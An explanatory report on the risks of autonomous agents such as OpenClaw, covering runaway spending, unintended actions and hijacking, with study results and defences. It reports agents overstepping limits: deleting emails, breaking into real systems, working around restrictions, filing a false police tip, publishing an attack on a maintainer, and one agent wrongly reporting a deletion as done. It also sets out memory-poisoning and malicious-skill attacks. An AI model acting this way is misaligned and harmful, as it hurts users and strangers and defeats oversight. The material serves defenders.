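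The main experiment had 243 runs on six families of models. For each run, the researchers divided the total input tokens across all calls by those in the first call. The highest ratio was 14,293. They also had prices for 78 sessions, 69 of them attacks. The most expensive attack cost $3.40, while the most expensive harmless session cost 2.5 cents.

Both results can be true because the ratio depends heavily on the size of the first call. If the first call contains only 100 tokens, 14,293 times as much is 1.4 million tokens, which costs $3.57 at $2.50 per million. If the same attack took place over ten calls against an agent that starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, the attacker would add the same amount of text, but the ratio would fall to about 150. A long run can also have a high ratio without an attacker. The harmless 400-step run used earlier to illustrate the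 cost formula processed 16,360 times as many tokens as its first call.

An operator therefore cannot estimate the possible damage by multiplying a normal bill by 14,293. The damage could still exceed $3.40, because the researchers capped both turns and spending, and the runs averaged only about six turns. Suppose each of an attacker's replies adds 1,000 tokens. Over six calls, this adds 15,000 input tokens, which cost 12 cents at Fable 5.2's full price. Over 400 calls, it adds 79.8 million tokens, which cost $638, although ideal caching would reduce this to about $20.

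The attacker also has to keep the agent working. With one version of Meta's Llama model, all nine runs of the simplest attack ended within two turns. In a separate test of four-turn sessions, the simplest attack raised the cost by 25% to 31% compared with harmless sessions, and one that began with small replies did not raise it noticeably. This kind of attack therefore poses little risk to someone who watches a short session, but much more to someone who leaves an agent working overnight without a spending limit.

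Other studies report very different multipliers. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) altered tools so that models wrote long, useless text over many calls before receiving the answer they needed. In the most extreme result, Mistral Large produced 57,255 output tokens per query instead of 87, or 658 times as many. At Fable 5.2's output price, that would raise the cost per query from about a third of a cent to $2.29. The models usually still completed the user's task.

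Zhang and colleagues also summarise Clawdrain, a study that used a malicious skill to attack OpenClaw, and AgentDoS, the study of 20 open-source agents mentioned earlier.

| Study | What it measured | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Total input tokens relative to the first call | Test harness using several models | Up to 14,293 times |
| Zhou and colleagues | Output tokens per query relative to a harmless run | Simulator | Up to 658 times |
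| Clawdrain | Increase in token use | OpenClaw with a real API | 6 to 7 times, and about 9 in one type of failure |
| AgentDoS | Flaws that can exhaust resources | 20 open-source agents | 36 flaws in 16 agents |

Clawdrain's result is probably the most informative for someone running OpenClaw because it comes from that harness in close to normal use. A bill six or seven times the usual size is unpleasant, but much less alarming than the larger ratios suggest. It is unknown how often anyone tries such an attack, and Zhang and colleagues did not estimate this or ask what an attacker would gain. Attackers usually make no money from it, though annoyance was enough of a motive for the DN42 volunteers.

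### Hard caps and late bills

A hard cap stops spending at a set amount, while a warning only sends a notification. The Codex developer's $600 limit evidently did not stop the spending. According to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, an operator can now set a monthly limit for a whole organisation or for one project, but requests will fail at that limit only if the operator also turns on a separate setting called "Enforce a hard limit". Advice about these settings goes out of date quickly. By May 2026, participants in the forum thread *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing* had concluded that OpenAI's budget settings only produced alerts. In another thread, *How to set organization usage limits?*, a user recalled that the company had once offered hard limits and then removed them.

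The other large providers also offer ways to stop spending. The table combines rules from OpenAI, Anthropic's *Rate limits*, Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, and the AWS documentation that Kelly quotes.

| Provider | What happens at the limit | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | API requests fail if the operator has enforced the limit | Not instantaneous, so spending can go slightly over |
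| Anthropic | API requests fail at the operator's own limit or the company's monthly cap | None stated |
| Google (Gemini API) | A project's spending stops at its monthly cap | About 10 minutes, and the operator pays for the excess |
| AWS Budgets | Sends alerts, and can also block new resources | Information typically updates every 8 to 12 hours |

Anthropic caps spending at $500, $1,000 or $200,000 a month, depending on the customer's tier. Google's *Billing* lists a cap of $250 for the lowest paid tier. Mistral AI's *Usage limits* describes a monthly cap for each workspace, and the company rejects requests once a workspace reaches it.

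A ten-minute delay is usually tolerable because providers also limit how fast a customer can use tokens. At Anthropic's standard rate limits for Fable 5.2, ten minutes of uncached input and output would cost at most $80 in the lowest tier and $640 in the highest. AWS's slower updates are a bigger problem. If the DN42 charges built up evenly over a day, $2,200 to $3,300 could have accumulated between updates.

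Sometimes the delay is much longer than the provider promises. In *Deep Research Max stuck in 92h loop, spend cap failed*, a Google customer describes setting a cap of €8 and learning four days later of a €138 debt. A research agent had processed more than 26 million input tokens after reporting that it had failed. Google reduced the debt but would not cancel it. In April 2026, an OpenClaw user reported a similar experience with OpenAI in *$563.88 debt accrued on a $5 Prepaid Account*. Both reports come from the customers themselves, but they give operators a reason to set a cap below the most they can afford to lose.

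A cap may also not cover the service on which the agent spends money. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* lists four eligible services, including the Gemini API but not ordinary rented servers like those in the DN42 case. Each cap applies to one service in one project. Limits on model spending would not have reduced the DN42 operator's AWS bill.

Most of these caps run for a calendar month, so an agent with a $600 cap can spend all $600 in one night. Shorter periods suit unattended work better. Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* describes daily and weekly caps for each developer, which the gateway checks at every request. If the agent shares a project with a company's website, reaching a monthly cap may also take the website's AI features offline until the next month.

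### Separate keys and limited approval

Giving the agent its own project, key and small cap prevents it from using up another program's allowance. It also lets the operator see how much the agent spends. The Codex developer could not work out how much the agent had spent on Gemini because the production app used the same key.

A separate key gives little protection if the agent can find the others. After the incident, dev112 disabled the keys in the configuration file, stopped the Codex processes and replaced the keys. Another forum participant recommended giving the agent its own user account, with permissions that keep it out of other files. This is safer than moving a key to a less obvious folder, since the Codex session had already looked outside its own folder.

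Some tasks require a key that can buy things, but the operator can restrict what the key allows, for instance to a few small servers. Kelly notes that AWS permission policies and quotas can block a request immediately, without waiting for billing data. They cannot track a task's total spending, so a long series of permitted purchases could still become expensive.

Participants in the Codex discussion wanted the agent to ask for approval of a specific sum, such as $20 for the current task, because they expected people to click through a simple yes-or-no prompt without thinking. But a prompt in the main program would not have been enough. According to dev112, Codex did stop at its subscription limit and offer a choice between waiting and paying for the API, and nobody chose to pay. The scripts were separate programs and never reached that prompt. An approved sum would limit their spending only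 if it applied to the key they use.

The developer has also added a rule to the agent's instructions that forbids paid external calls and requires it to save its progress and stop when it reaches a limit. This is free and might well have prevented the incident. The DN42 agent asked before writing to a repository because its instructions required permission. But a model can misread or fail to follow an instruction, so the rule is useful alongside a restricted key but can't replace it.

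### Checks before text returns to the context

Denial of wallet needs a different defence because the agent may be authorised to make every call. Zhang and colleagues propose that the harness check a tool's output before sending it back to the model. Their system measures the context's total size and growth rate, how often the agent has used tools and how much the session has cost. If any of these exceeds its limit, the harness stops calling the model.

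The researchers replayed 41 recorded attacks through the system at strict, moderate and relaxed settings, and it stopped all 41 at every setting. The check on growth stopped most of them. At the moderate setting, the system also interrupted 2 of 1,050 harmless runs. In 25 live attack sessions, the checks stopped 23, and the provider rejected the other two because the requests were too large.

An attacker who knows the limits can try to stay below them. The researchers constructed seven such cases, and the most expensive reached $0.105 before the system stopped it. This slightly exceeded the $0.10 limit because the full price of a call is available only after the harness makes it. The researchers designed these attacks themselves, but a limit on total cost should also restrict an unfamiliar attack that spends money through the harness. Such a limit would not have stopped the Codex scripts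 or the DN42 servers, since the harness did not make those purchases.

Few tool developers have built in such protection. Zhang and colleagues examined the full code of 95 randomly chosen public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, which links models to tools. Only 17 had any of the four kinds of safeguard, and just one limited cost. Because the sample is small, the true share with any safeguard could plausibly be from 12% to 27%.

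These repositories mostly contain tools or the software that connects them, but the researchers argue that the harness should do the checking, so the audit does not show that 94 of 95 agents lack a spending limit. The researchers reported the problem to the maintainers of the protocol's Python software, who closed the report and replied that the application running the agent was responsible for limiting what went back into the context.

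## Actions the user did not intend

The Codex and DN42 agents spent money that nobody had clearly authorised. Their purchases are examples of unintended actions, which the operator did not want and no outsider steered. Such actions can happen even when the software works correctly. The model can produce a sensible continuation of the text in its context, and the harness can carry out the request exactly, but the operator would have refused if asked.

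An agent may take an unintended action because its instruction was ambiguous or had dropped out of the context by the time it mattered. It may also act on a false assumption about its situation, or pursue its goal past limits that the operator took for granted and never wrote down. One incident can have several of these causes, but each needs a different fix.

### Broad permission and a dating profile

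OpenClaw's popularity led to websites that agents use on people's behalf. *Hot bots* (AFP, in The Star, 2026) describes MoltMatch, an experimental dating site where agents flirt for people, sometimes without their knowledge. Computer science student Jack Luo's assistant described him on the site as someone who would build you a custom AI tool and then "take you on a midnight ride to watch the city lights".

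According to Claw Times, a small website, Luo had given the agent broad permissions and found the dating profile only after the agent had published it. The site says the agent created the profile because it inferred that Luo would want one. That may be right, but it is a guess about how the model arrived at the action. The site's account is also more dramatic than AFP's.

When Marta, the pottery teacher, asked her agent to "tell everyone" about a cancelled class, "everyone" could mean two things and the model chose the wrong one. The ambiguity in Luo's case was broader. Permissions determine which actions the harness allows, but not which of those the operator wants. If an operator gives an agent access to a browser and asks it to be useful, the model has to decide what would be useful, and signing up for a website that invites agents is an easy choice. Few people think to write a rule against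 signing them up for a dating site, because a human assistant would know not to do it.

### The instruction that dropped out of the context

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an OpenClaw agent to her main inbox. TechBriefly (2026) reports that she asked it to suggest which messages to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had handled a test inbox well for weeks, but in the main inbox it deleted more than 200 emails. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

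TechBriefly reported that the agent ignored Yue's instruction, but according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, Yue said the agent lost the instruction during context compaction, in which the harness replaces older parts of a long conversation with a summary.

The test inbox was too small to reveal the problem, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the model has room for 200,000 tokens and an average email takes 500. A test inbox of 100 messages takes 50,000 tokens, so the harness never has to shorten the history. A main inbox of 5,000 messages takes 2.5 million, so the harness has to compact the history about a dozen times, and every summary has to preserve the requirement to get permission. If one summary records the job only as "cleaning up the inbox", the model no longer has that requirement in its context and may delete mail without asking.

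OpenClaw has some protection against this. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how the harness inserts a set of instruction files into the context on every turn and prompts the model to save important information before compaction. A rule in one of those files is therefore much safer than a rule in the chat, although the agent can edit the files.

Yue also sent repeated commands to stop. The harness delivers a chat message to the model only as more text, and the message may have to wait while the agent works through its current task. Ending the program on the computer does not depend on the model, so an operator who will be away from the machine needs a way to do that remotely.

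The story comes from Yue's posts on X. The AI Incident Database describes an attempt to delete the emails, while TechBriefly describes a completed deletion. But Yue had little reason to invent an episode that embarrassed her professionally, and compaction is a known weakness of long sessions.

### Real systems mistaken for a simulation

To test whether their models can hack, companies have them attack mock networks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models broke into real systems belonging to other organisations. In the test instructions, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but because of a configuration error it was online.

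The testers would have wanted the break-ins if the instructions had been accurate. But the models' wrong belief doesn't fully explain what they did. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and called the behaviour misaligned. An operator could cause a similar but smaller accident by telling an agent that a folder is a spare copy when it is the only one. Whether the agent checks before emptying the folder depends on the model.

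### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Most tasks have unwritten limits. The Codex session crossed one when it used a key from the developer's own app to finish its batch. A better-known case involved Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library.

In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun submitted code for a possible minor speed improvement (Willison, 2026). According to PC Gamer, Shambaugh closed the request because the task was open only to human contributors. The agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to a blog post it had written about him. The post, quoted by 404 Media, accused Shambaugh of "gatekeeping" and complained that he had rejected the code because of who wrote it, not because it was wrong.

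The agent's anonymous operator later came forward. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog, reproduces the operator's statement and the file that defined the agent's personality. The operator had set up OpenClaw on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and switched between models from several providers. The agent's job was to find bugs in scientific software, fix them, submit the fixes and blog frequently about its work. When it reported a comment on one of its submissions, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

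According to the statement, the operator neither ordered the attack nor read it before publication. After the agent reported negative reactions, the operator told it "you should act more professional". The agent wrote an apology. The operator kept it running for six days after the attack and has not explained why.

The agent may still have been pursuing its goal, since public pressure on the reviewer who had blocked its contribution was a possible way to get the code accepted. But the personality file suggests a simpler explanation. It described the model as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions and not to let humans "bully or intimidate" it. A model that continues text in that character might well answer a rejection with an angry essay, whether or not the essay helps to get the code accepted. If the agent was acting in character, a different personality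 file might have been enough to prevent the essay, but if it was pursuing its goal, the operator needed to limit how it could respond to a refusal.

### Whether the operator intended the attack

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without its operator's instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that there was no agent and a human wrote it or prompted a chatbot to write it. He may be biased because the post attacked him, but he lists evidence both for and against the explanation he favors.

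Some evidence suggests that the agent acted without the operator's direction. Its code request, the attack and the apology came within 59 hours of continuous activity. The agent produced posts of about 1,000 words faster than a person could have researched and typed them, and their style differs from the operator's misspelled statement. It also attacked nobody else, which would be odd if someone had been using it to cause trouble. But the operator is anonymous, could have sent the agent messages throughout, and may have made up both the statement and the file. Nobody outside has the agent's full records.

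If the operator's account is true, they did not intend the attack, even though they had given the agent vague instructions to be combative. Someone who asks for strong opinions probably wants a blunt coding assistant, and few would want it to research and attack a stranger. The file also contained the rule "Don't be an asshole". But the operator was careless, because the instructions made an attack more likely and easier to foresee.

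There is some case for calling the attack intended. The operator called the project a "social experiment", and someone who runs an experiment to see what happens has a weaker claim that a particular outcome was unwanted. The order to respond without asking also removed the step at which the operator would have seen the draft. A second attack would have been much harder to call unintended, because by then the operator knew about the reaction and had left the agent running.

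The operator may not have written the combative lines. OpenClaw's default personality file includes an invitation for the agent to update it, and the operator claims not to know when "Don't stand down" appeared. Some lines read like a human's work and others like a model's. Shambaugh thinks the operator wrote part of the file and the agent added to it. If so, the operator was careless partly because they let the agent rewrite its own instructions and did not read the changes.

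### Tasks built to cause trouble

In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) tested how readily agents pursue a goal when they should stop or ask, a tendency the researchers call "blind goal-directedness". The team, from Microsoft, NVIDIA and the University of California, Riverside, wrote 90 tasks for agents that operate a desktop computer. They ran the tasks on virtual machines with nine models and allowed up to 15 steps per task.

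One of the nine models, o4-mini, also served as the judge. It read each agent's reasoning and actions and decided whether the agent had formed an undesired intention, and then whether it had carried the intention out. These are the averages across the nine models:

| Type of task (30 of each) | Example | Undesired intention | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that appears only in context | Post the contents of a file as a comment, when the file contains a death threat | 81.1% | 52.5% |
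| Ambiguous request | Run "the script" that tidies a folder that contains two scripts | 74.0% | 42.6% |
| Contradictory or impossible goal | Protect confidential files by giving every user full access to them | 87.4% | 28.9% |
| All tasks | | 80.8% | 41.3% |

The figure of about 80% therefore describes intentions, and agents completed the undesired action about half as often. Part of the difference comes from lack of skill. Llama-3.2-11B, a small open-weight model, formed an undesired intention in 88.8% of tasks but carried it out in only 17.7%. For DeepSeek-R1, a much more capable open-weight model, the rates were 95.5% and 57.7%. If an operator replaces a weak model with a stronger one, the agent may complete undesired actions that it previously failed to carry out. Greater capability does not have to mean more harm, though, since Claude Opus 4 had the lowest rate of undesired intentions,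 at 63.3%.

Some agents identified the problem in their reasoning but acted anyway. In one run, o4-mini noted that opening the files to every user was insecure, recommended a safer setting, and then applied the insecure one. Claude Sonnet 4 recognised that a 20,000-gigabyte partition would not fit on a 54-gigabyte disk, but went ahead because the user had asked.

The researchers also added cautionary text to the agents' instructions. One version, which told the agent to pause and reflect before each step, reduced the rate of undesired intentions from 63.3% to 21.1% for Claude Opus 4 and from 84.4% to 44.4% for GPT-4.1. These are large reductions for a few added sentences, but few people would accept the remaining risk to their only copy of a file.

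It is debatable whether every task measures unintended actions. When a user explicitly asks for full access to a set of files, an agent that complies is doing what the user asked, even if this defeats the stated purpose. The judge was fairly accurate on 48 runs of GPT-4.1 that people also labelled. It caught every undesired intention, but about one in eleven of its flags was a false alarm. All nine models are now old, so the results may not apply to current ones.

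### Live agents in a laboratory

Shapira and colleagues chose a realistic setting over controlled tasks. They set up six OpenClaw agents on separate virtual machines, four using the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two using Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, a chat server, memory and unrestricted shell access. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers talked to them and tried to make them fail. The team describes eleven cases in detail, many of which involve outsiders steering the agents.

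An agent can choose a method far out of proportion to the task. In one case, a researcher emailed a secret to an agent called Ash, which belonged to someone else, and later asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting email. When the researcher kept pressing, Ash raised the possibility of resetting the whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" option. The researcher agreed, then confirmed when Ash asked, and Ash wiped its local mail setup.

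The owner had to reinstall the mail system by hand. Ash reported that it had deleted the secret, but the secret email was still in the online mailbox because the reset affected only Ash's own machine. Ash did not suggest the simplest solution, which was for the researcher to change the supposed password she wanted to protect. The episode is close to a hijack because an outsider's request started it, but Ash had proposed the destructive method itself.

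The same agents were often surprisingly passive. They rarely used their scheduled wake-ups to work through long projects unless explicitly told to, and they tended to ask their owners for detailed guidance even when told to act independently. Faults in OpenClaw's scheduling may explain some of this, but the researchers saw little change after they fixed the setup. An agent can therefore ask too many questions about a routine installation and still destroy a mailbox at a stranger's request.

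The team looked for examples of failure and did not try to estimate how often failures occur. That rate cannot be estimated from eleven cases produced by two weeks of deliberate provocation.

### How often it happens in ordinary use

Shayegani and colleagues refined the desktop experiment's tasks in pilot runs until the tasks reliably produced the behaviour, so the reported percentages are not failure rates for ordinary requests. To estimate that rate, an operator would also need to know how often such situations arise in everyday use.

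Suppose an agent handles 50 ordinary requests a day, one in 200 contains a trap of this kind, and the agent falls into 41.3% of these traps. It would cause an incident about every ten days. If only one request in 10,000 contained such a trap, the same agent would cause an incident about every 16 months, although its benchmark result would be identical. Both estimates assume that naturally occurring traps are as effective as the ones the researchers designed.

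hugobowne's *Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarises figures that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview. In a test where evaluators supplied the beginning of the model's output, the model behaved destructively 18% to 25% of the time. In monitored work, it got around a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of individual outputs. The two figures cover different behaviours, so their ratio is meaningless, but the rate in the test was far higher.

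A rate per completion can also understate the share of runs affected. If each completion is one model call and these events occurred independently, a rate of 0.01% would affect about 4% of runs with 400 calls. The actual rate was below 0.01%, by an unknown amount.

Tests of hacking ability show a similar spread. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the testers had switched off its cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people or organisations.

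By contrast, Anthropic found three of its four break-ins by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. That is roughly one break-in per 47,000 transcripts. The fourth was in transcripts the search missed, and a later scan of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe. Dividing four by 481 million would give a misleadingly low rate, because most of those transcripts had nothing to do with hacking. The institute's count is also broader, since it includes any unsanctioned action that affected outsiders, while Anthropic's four incidents all involved unauthorised access to someone's system.

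None of these numbers applies directly to a person who uses OpenClaw to sort email, because the failure rate depends on the model, the task, the agent's access and how severe a failure must be to count.

### Closed systems under professional supervision

Agents take unintended actions even at Anthropic, which controls its models, writes its own tests and employs people to examine the results. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four types from tests and everyday work at the company. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

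Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing sample tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page, about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, had a police tip form. Claude filled it in and wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the page contained no description.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the test's instructions, which prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything "destructive", but not submitting forms in general. The problem is similar to the one with Luo's broad permissions, although Anthropic's staff had taken more care. They had written rules against what they thought might go wrong, and the agent took an action that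 the rules did not cover.

The police flagged the tip as spam and did not investigate it. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic notified them on 7 October, more than 11 weeks after the agent submitted the tip. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access in its internal tests until it is confident in its monitoring.

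Claude's workarounds also resemble the Codex incident, since in both cases the agent got around a restriction. Anthropic considers all these cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins and says they had minimal impact. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but the police account of the false tip is consistent with it.

These cases show that agents can fail this way without an open harness. They don't establish whether open agents fail more often, because Anthropic runs far more tests than any hobbyist and is much better equipped to discover mistakes. Anthropic found these actions by reviewing its own records, whereas an OpenClaw operator may never find out that their agent submitted a strange form overnight.

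### Approval prompts

With an approval prompt, the harness waits for a person to approve an action before carrying it out. Yue had asked for this arrangement only in the chat, so it depended on the model following her instruction, which was eventually lost in compaction. If the harness itself blocks deletions until a person clicks to approve them, the safeguard still works after compaction.

The harness also has to check who answers a confirmation request. Ash rightly asked for confirmation before destroying its mail setup, but it asked the researcher who wanted the email deleted. A prompt sent to the owner's phone would probably have saved the mailbox.

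People stop reading confirmation prompts if they see too many of them. With one prompt per email, Yue would have had to click more than 200 times, and after the first fifty she might have approved the rest without reading them. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that confirmations cut the risk from its agent's mistakes by roughly 90%, but that figure in effect depends on the user reading them. Some developers have reduced the number of interruptions. TNW's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that, since mid-August 2026, Claude Code has by default chosen and run its tools without asking.

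One reply to this objection is to use fewer and better prompts. The harness can let the agent read and draft freely, and require approval only before the agent deletes, publishes, pays or contacts someone new. One prompt can cover a batch and show its size, such as "Delete 214 emails?" The operator can also approve a limit in advance, like the $20 budgets that participants in the Codex discussion suggested.

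This works only if the harness can recognise the actions that matter. A police tip form looks much like a search box to a browser tool. Requiring approval for every form would catch the false tip but would also interrupt a lot of ordinary browsing. TNW makes the related point that each small step in a series can be defensible even though nobody has approved the whole chain.

Software can do some of the checking instead. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier (a program that sorts actions into categories) that looks for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. When it detects this, it blocks the action before the harness runs it, ends the task and alerts a person. Repeated prompts don't tire it as they can a human reviewer, but it can only catch what its developers have trained it to recognise.

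Approval prompts help only if the operator wants them. A person who tells an agent "you respond, dont ask me" will probably switch them off, or approve an angry blog post without reading it.

### Permissions, undo and dry runs

Narrow permissions work even when nobody is watching the agent. If Yue's agent had been able to read her mail but not delete it, it could still have suggested what to remove. Luo's agent could not have published a profile if the harness had blocked it from creating accounts. Narrow permissions are less convenient, though, because the operator has to do the remaining work or grant more access later.

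Restricting one tool achieves little if the agent also has an unrestricted shell. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it looked for another method, and the one it found did more damage than deleting a single email would have. The operator therefore has to restrict every means by which the agent can reach the same account.

Permissions also protect only what the operator thought to protect. MJ Rathbun ran on an isolated machine with its own accounts, which was a sensible way to protect the operator's personal data. This did not protect Shambaugh, because the agent still had permission to post on its public blog.

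Undo is useful for mistakes that stay on the operator's own systems. A mail service can keep deleted messages for a few weeks, and a harness can save a copy of the files before each run. The backup has to be somewhere the agent cannot reach, since an agent with full access to a disk can delete any copies on it. Undo is much less useful once other people are involved, because they may have read a dating profile or a written attack on a stranger before the operator takes it down.

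In a dry run, the agent lists what it would do without doing it. Yue had essentially requested this, and the harness could have enforced it by giving the agent read-only access. The agent would list the messages to delete, Yue would review the list, and a simple program without a language model would then delete only the approved messages. The agent could not have deleted anything itself, even if a summary of the conversation had omitted Yue's instructions.

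The list can still be long and tedious to check, and some actions are difficult to rehearse. An agent can only find out what happens after it submits a web form by submitting it, either on the real website or on a copy that someone has built. Telling the model that it is only practising is no substitute for a copy, because Anthropic's test instructions had told Claude the same thing before it broke into real systems.

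## Agents taken over by outsiders

In August 2026, an Australian man's OpenClaw agent made the news for how it booked a gym class. According to TechSpot's *OpenClaw 2.0 lands with an easier setup and a rebuilt browser app* (2026), the man had asked only for a place in a morning class, but the agent found a flaw in the booking software and used it to jump the queue. This was an unintended action. It would have been a hijack if an outsider had taken control of the agent, for example by hiding text on the gym's website that made it forward the man's email to them.

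When an outsider hijacks an agent, the operator is a victim, unlike an operator who misuses one. Hijacking also differs from accidents, such as those caused by ambiguous instructions, because the attacker is trying to make the agent fail and can try different wording if an attempt fails. An agent that has behaved well through months of ordinary use may therefore still be easy to hijack.

### Instructions and data in one text

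An ordinary mail program can safely display the sentence "delete all my files" because it takes its commands from its own code and treats the message as data. An agent lacks this separation because the model receives the operator's request and a stranger's email in the same context. Krebs on Security (2026) describes such agents as blurring the lines between data and code.

A rule against following instructions in email is only a partial solution, because agents often have to act on email. If Marta's agent handles bookings for her pottery class, she wants it to act when a student emails "please move me to Thursday." The agent has to judge which requests Marta would accept, and an attacker can write one that looks acceptable.

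The damage depends on what else the agent can do. An agent that summarises public web pages, with no access to private data and no way to send messages, can be fooled into writing a bad summary but gives an attacker little to steal. Most people install OpenClaw because it can do more than that. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* points out that a single OpenClaw agent both reads untrusted text and carries out highly privileged actions.

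### How outsiders get in

Any page, document or email that an agent reads can contain a prompt injection. The outsider who wrote it may want to get private data or a payment, or to run up the operator's bill.

A malicious skill appears useful, but its written instructions can redirect the model much as a hostile email can. The computer can also run any code in the skill without the model reading it.

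Attackers can prolong a hijack by altering the agent's memory. OpenClaw loads its memory and personality files into each new session, so a false entry planted by an email can influence the agent long after the email is gone. Palo Alto Networks found that OpenClaw stored web content, the user's commands and the output of skills in the same way, without recording how much to trust each or when it should expire.

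If an agent's control panel accepts commands from the internet without checking who sent them, an outsider can give orders as though they were the operator, without having to fool the model. Keeping the panel off the internet does not always prevent such attacks. In their survey of OpenClaw's security, Wang and colleagues cite a finding by the security company Oasis Security that a malicious web page could hijack an agent on the visitor's own computer during ordinary browsing.

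### A test on a live installation

*Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) measures what altered memory, personality files and skills can do. The researchers attacked an OpenClaw installation on a Mac Mini, which they had connected to a real Gmail account, local files and the payment service Stripe in test mode. They controlled all the accounts. They chose twelve harmful outcomes: six leaks, such as sending a passport scan or API keys to an outsider, and six actions that are hard to reverse, such as refunding every recent payment or permanently deleting email.

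Most attacks had two steps. The researchers first changed something the agent would keep, then, usually in a new session, sent a request that would cause harm if the agent relied on the change. In one case, they had the agent record a false habit of issuing refunds. When they later asked for "the usual refund pass", the agent refunded a batch of payments without asking for confirmation. Without the false memory, it had treated the refunds as a serious financial action and asked first.

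Each model faced 88 cases, 12 of them with nothing altered, and the researchers ran every case five times. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent acted without asking. A refusal, a question or a request for confirmation counted as a successful defence. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, by what the researchers had altered:

| Altered | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Average |
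|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26.7% | 36.7% | 25.0% | 10.0% | 24.6% |
| Memory | 89.2% | 83.3% | 80.8% | 44.2% | 74.4% |
| Personality and profile files | 85.4% | 75.4% | 63.1% | 33.1% | 64.3% |
| Skills | 88.5% | 71.5% | 57.7% | 55.4% | 68.3% |

About a quarter of the harmful requests succeeded even when nothing had been altered. Tampering raised the success rate for every model, and the researchers conclude that the weakness is in the agent's design rather than in any particular model. That is only partly convincing, because the model also made a large difference, and attacks that altered the agent's memory succeeded twice as often on Sonnet 4.5 as on Opus 4.6.

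Opus 4.6 followed harmful written instructions in a skill only 3.3% of the time, but it ran harmful scripts every time. One such skill looked up the computer's internet address, as promised, while its script deleted the agent's whole workspace in the background. Even strong resistance to manipulation gives no protection if the model doesn't open the script before running it. GPT-5.4 sometimes read the script first and refused to run it, so scripts succeeded 77.1% of the time.

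These percentages don't measure the chance that a random malicious email will take over an agent, because the researchers sent their changes to the agent as chat messages or installed the skills themselves, a step at which a real outsider might fail. They also wrote the later requests to fit the changes, while a real attacker might have to wait for the operator to ask for something suitable. Once false long-term memories reached the agent, however, three of the four models stored at least 98% of them, and Opus 4.6 stored 75%.

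### Defences in the live test

The researchers tried three defences on Sonnet 4.5, the model with the highest success rates after tampering. They added facts to its memory, such as that refunds are irreversible, or rules to its standing instructions, such as to confirm before acting on outside systems. The third defence was a security skill with a checklist for the agent to go through before each action. The columns show what the researchers had altered:

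| Defence | Nothing | Memory | Personality and profile files | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 89.2% | 85.4% | 88.5% |
| Facts in memory | 8.3% | 35.8% | 36.2% | 76.9% |
| Rules in instructions | 13.3% | 55.0% | 49.2% | 75.4% |
| Checklist | 1.7% | 17.5% | 9.2% | 63.8% |

The checklist clearly worked best, but only when the harness loaded it at the start of each session. Installing it and leaving the agent to find it had little effect. The checklist was also much less effective against malicious skills, because a script can do damage without the model considering the action.

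In a separate test on all four models, the researchers told the agent to wait for its owner's approval before changing its memory or personality files. The share of malicious changes that got through fell from 87% to 5% on average. The share of harmless updates that got through fell almost as far, from 100% to about 6%, which the researchers describe as freezing the agent's ability to learn. That may be too pessimistic, because an owner who answers the approval requests could still let harmless updates through. However, these requests would add to the prompts that people tend to click through without reading.

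### The same attacks on different harnesses

Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, compared three harnesses on 406 tasks, using five models. The harnesses were OpenClaw; NemoClaw, which runs the gateway and the tools under separate user accounts; and SeClaw, a variant with a sandbox, checks on skills and memory, and several other defences. They ran the actual harness software in isolated containers with simulated Google services. In many tasks they planted fake passwords, then used a program to check whether any had appeared where they should not.

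| Model | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 67.2% | 68.5% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.7% | 69.7% | 21.9% |
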